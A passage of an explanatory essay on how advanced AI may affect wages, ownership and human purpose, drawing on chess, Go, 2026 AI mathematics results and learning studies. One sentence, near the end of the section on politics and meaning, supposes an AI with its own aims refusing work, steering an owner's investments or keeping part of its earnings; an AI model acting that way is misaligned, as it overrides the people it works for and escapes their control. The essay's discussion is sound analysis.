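Labour's share of output can fall sharply without anyone becoming poorer. If workers earn 60 out of a total output of 100, their share is 60%. If output then grows to 1,000 and they still earn 60, their share falls to 6%, but they can buy as much as before if prices haven't changed.

Restrepo expects labour's share to approach zero, and his figures allow a rough estimate of how fast. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match that of the brains after about 16 years, and labour's share could then be at most a half. Ten years later it could be at most 0.1%. Estimates of the brain's capacity are very rough, but at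 this rate of growth a thousandfold error would move the dates by only ten years.

The condition about prices matters because the absolute form of disempowerment, in which others outbid people for necessities, could happen even if wages held steady. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) makes this objection about food, and it also applies to land. Suppose that everyone spends a fifth of their income on land and housing, that the supply is fixed, and that workers rent. At first, workers spend 12 of the 20 that goes on land, and occupy 60% of it. After the growth, they have the same income and still spend 12, but the total is 200, so they occupy 6%, a tenth of the space they had before. Workers who owned their homes would escape this, and tenants might too if rich people's demand for land grew more slowly than their income.

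Research from 2026 mostly supports the view that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. But if one share maximises wages for a given amount of capital per worker, a share far below it would reduce wages. The estimates therefore support further automation from today's level, but they don't show that wages would keep rising as labour's share approached zero.

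*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. AI lowers labour's share of income if it is a close enough substitute for workers, but it lowers wages only if it is an even closer substitute. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that pay could rise for people who can check AI's output, as long as they remain scarce. Being able to check output would offer little protection if AI also became better at it.

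### Work that people want a person to do

These results change if buyers want a person to do the work. Korinek and Suh describe jobs that society keeps for people although machines could do them, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, as "nostalgic jobs". Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. But they may not last, because AI judges might become so much fairer than human judges that people could no longer justify keeping the human ones, and a robot priest might be impossible to tell from a human.

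Alex Imas's *What will be scarce?* makes the most developed case that such demand could be large. He defines a "relational sector" where the person is part of what the customer pays for, as with therapists, teachers and bespoke tailors. As people get richer, they buy different things, not just more. American farms employed about 40% of workers in 1900 and employ under 2% today, because people who could afford enough food spent their extra income elsewhere. Imas expects a similar shift towards relational services once AI makes most products cheap. He notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. Relational occupations already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

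Those figures measure how large these sectors are, but not how much people value having a human do the work. A hospital employs nurses today because no machine can do their job. To learn whether patients want a human nurse, someone would have to offer them an equally good machine and see how much more they would pay for a human. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas says that economists don't have such data and can't say which jobs are relational.

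Some direct evidence comes from art. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for prints and varied how many copies existed and whether AI had helped to make them. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to the value of AI-generated work. This suggests that people see AI work as easy to reproduce. The experiment didn't measure what people would pay for human work in other fields, such as accounting.

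In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the preference in a small market with real money. Participants, including 180 people with creative jobs, improved simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. AI designed other games alone, from one prompt and without testing the result. Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI-designed games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, which is no real difference. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their payment didn't help the human-designed games either.

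This is the best evidence so far against a general preference for human-made products, but it comes from games made by strangers, which people played for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann say it may not apply to stars in music or books, and that familiarity between maker and buyer might matter. People know a therapist they have seen for years much better than they know an anonymous game designer.

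Buyers in the experiment couldn't tell human games from AI ones, so even buyers who strongly prefer human work would need reliable proof of who made what. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for such checks but acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically documented demand for human-made goods rising with their price, as is said to happen with some luxuries.

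Philip Trammell, an economist interviewed alongside Imas, doubts that the sector will grow as a share of spending. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who expects people to tire of yurts and horses as they get richer and spend all their money on singers. But people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending is still close to zero. AI would probably invent new products faster than ever. Imas replies that many relational jobs aren't performances. Machines could do a doctor's paperwork while patients still paid for a person to explain the diagnosis.

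Trammell's objection is strong against the claim that labour will keep its present share, but Imas makes a weaker claim, and a small share may be enough. In an economy of 1,000, if a fifth of all spending went to workers because they were human, they would earn 200, more than three times the original 60. At 1%, they would earn 10 from this source. The existing evidence doesn't show which is closer. Employment so far doesn't settle it either. Imas said in 2026 that the share of prime-age Americans in work was the highest since 2000, but AI still couldn't do most jobs then.

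### Who owns the machines

How people live after this growth depends partly on who owns the machines. Suppose the economy that grew from 100 to 1,000 has 100 households, each earning 0.6 from work. If they own the machines equally, each also receives 9.4 from capital. A household that stopped working would lose only 6% of its income, so its members could spend their time on children, music or a football club. Reprioritisation needs people to have this kind of income. If one household owns all the machines, the other 99 still earn 0.6 each and can't afford to stop working. Their work is now a small part of the economy, and they lose bargaining power, as they would in gradual disempowerment.

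Restrepo mentions two ways to spread the income. Governments could pay everyone a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share the returns. Korinek and Suh examine a third policy, slowing automation. In their 20-year simulation, a government that wants the highest wage growth starts holding automation back after year 14. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually gives up nearly all the output it could have had. If a government can tax the owners of the machines, this is a very expensive way to help workers. If it can't, slowing automation may be workers' only protection, and they would need it before the owners became too powerful to tax.

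Pueyo suggests that owners might not be safe either, because firms with no effective human owner could reinvest all their profits and outgrow other firms. This is a thought experiment about extreme free-market policies, and company law could prevent this outcome.

### Politics, meaning and AI's own aims

None of these models addresses whether a government would share the income. Imas told Patel that neither his models nor Trammell's include any political economy, and that the speed of job losses could matter as much as their number. A rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points in a few months would be a national emergency, and governments acted quickly in the pandemic. A slow loss of jobs might never prompt a response. American telephone companies took from about 1920 to 1940 to replace their operators, many of whom moved to worse-paid jobs.

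The models also measure work by what it produces and pays. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 81% of designers were at least moderately proud of their game, and 92% were willing to pay something for the chance to design one. If AI had made all the games, buyers would have been better off and national income would have risen, but it would not have reflected the designers' lost pride. Restrepo raises the same problem outside his equations. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy "we would not be missed".

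Both main models treat AI as property that does what its owner wants, and all income in them goes to human workers or human owners of capital. An AI with aims of its own might refuse some work, steer an owner's investments towards those aims, or keep part of what it earned.

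## What happened in chess, Go and mathematics

Pride, boredom and rivalry may matter as much as wages in how people respond when a machine overtakes them. Chess players have lived with superior machines for about two decades, Go players for about one, and many mathematicians since 2026. Their behaviour is the closest thing to direct evidence about the four responses.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. For some years the best players could still draw matches against the best programs, but in 2006 Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to a program running on a personal computer. A free program on a phone would now beat any human player.

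People kept playing chess after programs surpassed them. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, after pandemic lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* had attracted many beginners. Many of those accounts are idle, and nobody knows how many people would have played if the programs had stayed weak, but superior machines clearly didn't put the public off. They also made chess easier to watch, because broadcasts now show a program's estimate of who is winning, so spectators can see when a champion has missed a move they could never have found themselves.

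Professional chess survived too, though it isn't obviously richer. Kasparov and his challenger played for $1.5 million in 1995, or about $3 million in 2024 prices. The 2024 match, in which 18-year-old Gukesh Dommaraju won the title, had a prize fund of $2.5 million.

Every serious player now trains with these programs, called engines. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, surprised grandmasters by how it gave up pieces for long-term pressure. Several of them, including Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, took up its ideas. But engines also let professionals prepare their opening moves so deeply that a game can be well under way before either player has to think. Carlsen now promotes a version of chess that shuffles the back row of pieces into one of 960 starting positions, which makes memorised openings nearly useless. He and others changed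 the rules to protect the part of chess they enjoyed, finding good moves for themselves.

Engines also made cheating easy, since a grandmaster may need only one or two hints to win a game. In 2019 someone photographed the grandmaster Igors Rausis in a toilet with a phone during a tournament in Strasbourg, and the world federation banned him for six years. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted cheating online as a teenager but denied cheating at the board, and nobody has proved that he did. Organisers now scan players for devices and delay broadcasts. A contest between people is worth watching only if the audience believes that people chose the moves, so chess needs proof of human origin, as handmade goods do.

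### How long people could improve on the engine

After his defeat, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which both players may consult a computer. In 1998 he drew such a match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers stopped both players from missing short tactical sequences, so Kasparov lost much of his advantage. In an online tournament in 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust. Business writers cited this result for years as evidence that a person with a machine would beat a machine alone.

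That was true for a while, and mixed teams still outscored unaided engines in a large tournament in 2014. But as engines improve, a person who overrules them does more harm. If a grandmaster finds the best move 90% of the time and an engine 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, a grandmaster who always overruled the engine would make 11 moves worse for every one they made better.

In correspondence chess, players may use engines and take days over a move. Nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws, so the human contribution now rarely wins a game. Perfect play may well lead to a draw, in which case a human partner could add little to a good engine. The useful partnership between humans and engines lasted perhaps 15 to 20 years after Deep Blue, which is shorter than most careers.

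### Lee Sedol and professional Go

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In a later interview with the New York Times he said he could no longer enjoy the game. He was also in a long dispute with the Korean professional association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

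Lee could still have competed to be the best human player, as chess champions do, but that was not enough for him. Most of his colleagues kept competing, including Ke Jie of China, who was the top-ranked player in the world when he lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017. Younger professionals built their style around what they learned from the programs.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the program's preferred move, which required evaluating 58 billion hypothetical positions. If the program's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player has lost three percentage points. Smaller losses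 mean better decisions. They also recorded how early each game first differed from every earlier game.

Scientific American reports that the quality of Go players' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also departed from familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves were on average worse than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better decisions. For example, professionals now often invade a corner in the opening, which teachers used to discourage.

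Shin and colleagues claim only that AI "may have improved" human decisions. Their caution is justified, because there was no comparison group of professionals who went without AI. Their measure is also open to question because it rewards moves that a program rates highly, so a player who had memorised the program's top-rated openings would score better without necessarily understanding more. A later study of nearly 750,000 moves, described in University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, also found that decisions improved as players adopted strategies suggested by AI. The gains were largest early in the game and among younger players. The larger early gains could reflect memorisation, since openings recur and later positions mostly don't, or real learning, since players are least certain what to do early in the game.

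On either reading, the arrival of a superior machine ended a long plateau in human play, which is the opposite of stagnation. But tournament rules still made professionals choose every move unaided, so they had to learn from the machine rather than leave the work to it. A profession that lets its members use AI at the decisive moment removes that incentive to learn.

Go also shows a risk of deferring to machines, because a machine that is far better than people on average can still be beaten by someone who knows where it fails. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a danger the program failed to detect. Researchers had found this weakness by training another program to look for it.

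### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics went through a similar change in about a year. FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains problems whose answers a computer can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no other system had solved. Epoch corrected the problem set between the two results, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections alone can't explain such a large rise.

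Those problems had known answers. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to an open problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

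Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed full solutions to roughly 6% of them. That rate is low, but human experts had not managed to solve these problems. An average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and his co-authors very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

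The most admired result concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. The Riemann Hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly ½. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the new result as a weaker version, in which no zero has a real part above ⅞. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human who proved this would win "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. Less than seven weeks later, the proof of the full hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude made the weaker result obsolete.

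### How far people have checked the results

Lean, the language used to certify that proof, checks every step of an argument that someone has translated into code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main October results had a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof.

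With 42% of the 372 results formally proved, about 216 have no formal proof. A specialist who took one month to check each one would need 18 years. Finding those 216 results took about 27 days of computing, at three hours each.

People still have to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The theorem assumes that natural numbers start at 1. If someone let them start at 0 in the code, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a counterexample, and a computer could certify that the theorem was false. When Leech and his co-authors wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

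The written proof and the code can also differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes solution. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. Anyone who studied the paper to learn why the result holds would therefore be studying an argument that no computer had verified.

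AI is also taking over much of the checking. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. No person had fully understood that proof, so mathematicians evidently relied on trust before AI as well. Axiom says it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers along the way.

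In the stagnation argument, handing the checking to machines is a step towards dependence. Mathematics is better protected from this than most fields because the core of Lean that accepts or rejects each step of a proof is small enough for experts to inspect, whereas no comparable program can certify something like a pension reform.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published one, a proof related to the Kakeya conjecture in geometry. Another contradicts the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that the people checking it include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999. The third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has not been independently confirmed. OpenAI is withholding it until a committee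 of five physicists is convinced that it is correct.

### Attitudes open to mathematicians

Klowden and Tao wrote their paper in March 2026, when they still thought that deep conjectures were beyond any fully autonomous AI. They describe a retreat into technique, alongside the Copernican view, denial and the expectation that AI will supersede all human thought. A mathematician could treat mathematics as only the manipulation of symbols by exact rules, and an artist could work to a client's specification without asking whether the result was good. Neither would then have to distinguish human work from a machine's. Klowden and Tao object that this does not help anyone decide what to investigate or how to motivate students.

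They think denial will become harder to defend as fewer things remain that only humans can do. In their Copernican view, human and artificial intelligence belong to the same category, as the Earth and other planets do, and neither has to be at the centre. People can still care most about human thought, just as they can care most about the Earth, while using other kinds of intelligence for practical ends or to look at their own from the outside.

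This is a good answer to the loss of status, but it does less for a working mathematician. A machine that proves a conjecture takes away a problem somebody was working on, while the Earth loses nothing because Jupiter is larger. Tao has since made a similar point. In *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, Bañuelos (2026) reports that Tao compares learning that a solution exists to hearing how a film ends, because mathematicians can no longer explore the problem in the same way. Tao had worked with OpenAI since 2023 but now believes it used mathematics for its own ends, to evaluate models. None of this contradicts the Copernican view, since someone can accept that a machine is intelligent and still object to what its owner does with it.

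### How mathematicians reacted

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected first impressions within days of the October release. Tim Santens had considered the zeta function result "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. Michael Douglas of Harvard told reporters that a new era had begun.

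Others couldn't read the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but would have thrown the paper "straight into the bin" as a journal editor. Mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell", their sense of whether it explains why something is true. Klowden and Tao had already warned that AI trained only to be correct could produce "odorless" proofs that pass every test but teach very little.

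Younger researchers had more at stake. Bañuelos reports that Constantin Kogler, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was writing about a conjecture when he learned that OpenAI had published a proof of it. GPT-6 Astra had found the first proof on 27 September, and Kogler and a colleague had spent ten days understanding and rewriting it. He posted their paper four hours after hearing of OpenAI's proof and thinks theirs is much better. Youness Lamzouri, of the University of Lorraine, saw amateurs use his method to get results from AI that they didn't understand, and now feels pressure to publish before companies or hobbyists do. Willison (2026), a software developer, had seen mathematicians online having "a collective burst of Deep Blue" over earlier, smaller results.

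More than 20 Fields medallists signed a declaration after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and over 8,000 people have since supported it. The signatories fear that ever faster production of true and false statements will destroy the conditions in which new ideas grow. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) formed after OpenAI approached some of its nine members, all prominent mathematicians and physicists. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that the members are unpaid and independent of the AI laboratories.

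AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If laboratories publish results that nobody yet understands, it asks them to pay for the work of understanding those results but let mathematicians direct it. It also asks them to publish their prompts, explain how they chose the problems and report how many they failed to solve.

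OpenAI followed part of this advice. It supplied formal proofs for some results, disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried, and announced support for workshops and conferences. But it released prompts for only ten proofs and continued testing. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the extremely specific questions, and suspect that the model generated them. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, people have already begun to lose the choice of what to discover, at least in OpenAI's research.

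The Association for Human Mathematics went further than the advisory group. Its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or to publish mathematics written by AI. It has 752 members, according to *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express. AHM (2026) called the October release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao shared the statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

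### The reactions sorted by response

| Response | Chess | Go | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | Little sign of it, though memorised openings replace some thinking | The reverse, since decisions improved after 2016 | Some amateurs publish AI results they don't understand |
| Replacement | Engines do the analysis and no longer need a human partner | Programs have become the authority on good moves | AI finds proofs and increasingly checks them |
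| Reprioritisation | People follow contests between humans, and some prefer shuffled starting positions | Human contests continue, but Lee Sedol stopped enjoying them | Many mathematicians put understanding above new proofs |
| Humility | Players accept an engine's verdict on their games | Professionals adopt moves that their teachers discouraged | Klowden and Tao's Copernican view |

In these fields, replacement has meant losing particular roles, not political power or lives. Lee's retirement and the Association for Human Mathematics' pledge fit none of the four responses well. Lee left because he still valued what he had lost to the machine. The association's members refuse to use the machines at all. That resembles humility about ambition, but they refuse mainly because they think mathematics exists for human understanding.

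### Why games may be a poor guide

Chess and Go are encouraging examples, but few other activities share their advantages. People play them for their own sake, and Suits defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Organisers can also ban machines from competitions. Two people can always play a new game, even if an engine would have played it better, but once an AI has proved a theorem, no mathematician can be the first to prove it.

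The engines also had no power over the players. They didn't set the rules or choose who could enter a tournament. In mathematics, however, the companies that own the best models choose which problems to attack and when to publish, and their rivalry can affect those choices. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI said it spent millions of dollars running its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

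Most chess and Go players have always earned their living from something else, and even professionals who quit could find other work. Lee, for example, has since lectured and designed board games. If AI did all paid work better, people who left one field would have no other field to move to. Looking at the people who still play also makes the outcome seem better than it was, because those who lost interest and stopped are much harder to count.

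Mathematics is a harder test than chess or Go because people also use its results. Chess audiences pay to watch humans, but a company that needs a faster algorithm will take it from a human or a machine. If the exponential time hypothesis is false, software engineers may benefit without caring whether anyone understands why. Funding for human understanding would then have to come from people who value it for itself or who need someone able to question the machines.

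After less than two months of reactions, it is too early to know whether universities will pay people to check and explain AI's discoveries. The experts examining the exponential time result have asked in an open letter how the profession should credit this work and how it should support students. If universities hire and promote people for it, understanding mathematics could remain a profession. If they continue to reward whoever publishes first, young mathematicians will have to compete for credit with machines that need about three hours per result.

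## Experiments and clinical studies on people who rely on AI

Professional Go players improved after machines overtook them, partly because tournament rules still required them to choose every move themselves. Most people who use AI at school or work have no such rule. Researchers have measured how AI affects their learning, their existing skills, the variety of their writing and their judgement.

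### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The classes differed only in what pupils could use while practising. Some had their notes and textbooks, some also had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and others had a tutoring version of the same chatbot.

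| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutoring version | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

The plain chatbot might have harmed pupils by teaching them mistakes, or by letting them copy answers instead of practising. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. If mistakes were the main problem, pupils should have done especially badly in the exam on the kinds of problem where the chatbot's reasoning had been wrong. They did not, so copying is the more likely cause.

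The tutoring version gave hints instead of the answer. It also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Because it differed from the plain chatbot in both ways, the trial can't show for certain which difference protected the pupils, though the evidence on copying suggests it was the hints.

Pupils who used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A school that relied on pupils' opinions to choose software would therefore misjudge both tools.

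The trial's main weakness is that it took place at a single school, with the exam following the practice in the same session. Pupils with the plain chatbot learned less from one practice period than other pupils did, but nobody in the trial became worse at mathematics. A good lesson the following week might have made up the difference.

### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar trial with 52 experienced programmers. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. All then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, though it is about 15% of the available marks. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, which means a typical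 programmer without AI would outscore about three-quarters of those with it. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
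| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how they worked. Someone who asks about concepts may be more curious or more able to begin with, so the table doesn't show that a person who changed their questions would learn more.

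The two groups differed most on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, while those with AI had run into a median of one. This result is the most direct experimental support for the enfeeblement argument, that people who stop doing a task also lose the ability to tell when the machine is wrong.

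But the programmers had little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same $150. An employee who expected to use the library for years might have asked more questions. The early pilots suggest that some people will use AI even when it is against the rules. In the first, about 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. Schools that want some assessments without AI will probably have to supervise them.

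### Results that point the other way

Other trials have produced conflicting results on whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people under supervision. Access to an assistant raised their later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. The review also covers a group of trials with 1,222 people in total, in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Most of this decline occurred among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

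In both cases people again chose how to use the AI. The Turkish trial is better evidence about design because the researchers decided which classes got which tool. An experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, also gave everyone in a group the same kind of help. Hints written by ChatGPT produced a 17% learning gain, compared with about 2% for no help, and did at least as well as hints written by human tutors. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) likewise links harm to general-purpose chatbots that pupils use without guidance. Microsoft has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI to schools, but the trials support it.

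A well-designed tool can avoid most of the harm to learning, so the stagnation argument is weaker here than it first appears. As with any AI tutor, it is still difficult to keep pupils using the tool when another chatbot would give them the answer at once.

The damage might also reach pupils through their teachers. FutureEd describes a draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, which had not been peer reviewed and reports a field experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the school mathematics trial, thinks teachers used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, so the materials were not good enough. If the result holds up, it matters more for stagnation than a pupil's bad mark, because a pupil who learns little from a chatbot usually still has a teacher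 who can correct the problem.

### Colonoscopies without the software

The best-known evidence of people losing a skill, rather than learning less, comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can point out suspected ones on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The Decoder reports that it covered 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, some before AI became routine at their centre and some afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

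The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. According to HMP Global Learning Network, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors were also experienced. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They said they read the result as "a genuine change in behavior".

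The design cannot rule out that other changes at the time AI arrived lowered the detection rate. Suppose that doctors find adenomas in 40% of patients who come because of a worrying test result and in 15% of everyone else. If the share of patients with a worrying result fell from 54% to 30%, the overall rate would fall from about 28% to about 22%, even if the doctors were as good as before. That would be a large change in a few months, so a different mix of patients probably doesn't explain the drop by itself. But a smaller change in the mix, together with a heavier workload or less time for each patient, could explain it.

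Awesome Capital (2025), which reposted a news report on the study, notes that colonoscopies with AI did not find significantly more adenomas than colonoscopies had before AI was introduced. In trials, AI usually raises the detection rate. Perhaps the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas and the AI only made up for this, or perhaps patients or working conditions had changed in a way that lowered detection with and without AI.

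A comparison group would help separate the two. If similar hospitals without AI had no fall over the same months, deskilling would be much more likely. Better still, researchers could choose at random which hospitals got the software first.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. The study's two periods lasted only three months each, a short time to forget something practised 2,000 times. Romańczyk, who was surprised by the result, told Rogelberg (2025) that he suspected over-reliance contributed. Doctors who expect software to point things out may search less carefully, and a lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. Nobody tested whether detection recovered after the doctors had worked without AI for a while. A hospital could find out by switching the software off on randomly chosen days, which would also give doctors the regular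 unaided practice that some experts recommend. Some patients would be less likely to get an early diagnosis on those days, so the hospital would need to be sure that the practice protected more people than it harmed.

### Stories that resemble each other

AI can also improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that AI was involved.

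Raters judged stories 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful when the writers had access to five AI-generated ideas. "Useful" meant more suitable for the audience and more likely to become a publishable book. Nearly all the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand.

Doshi and Hauser then measured how similar the stories were. They had a language model turn each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared each list with the average for the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores for stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are about a tenth of that range. Giving writers more ideas did little to restore variety, because all the ideas came from the same model.

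AI assistance improves individual stories but makes them more alike, which helps a reader who picks up one story but not a reader who wants a hundred different ones. No writer has a reason to give up AI alone, since doing so would make their own story worse and barely affect the overall variety.
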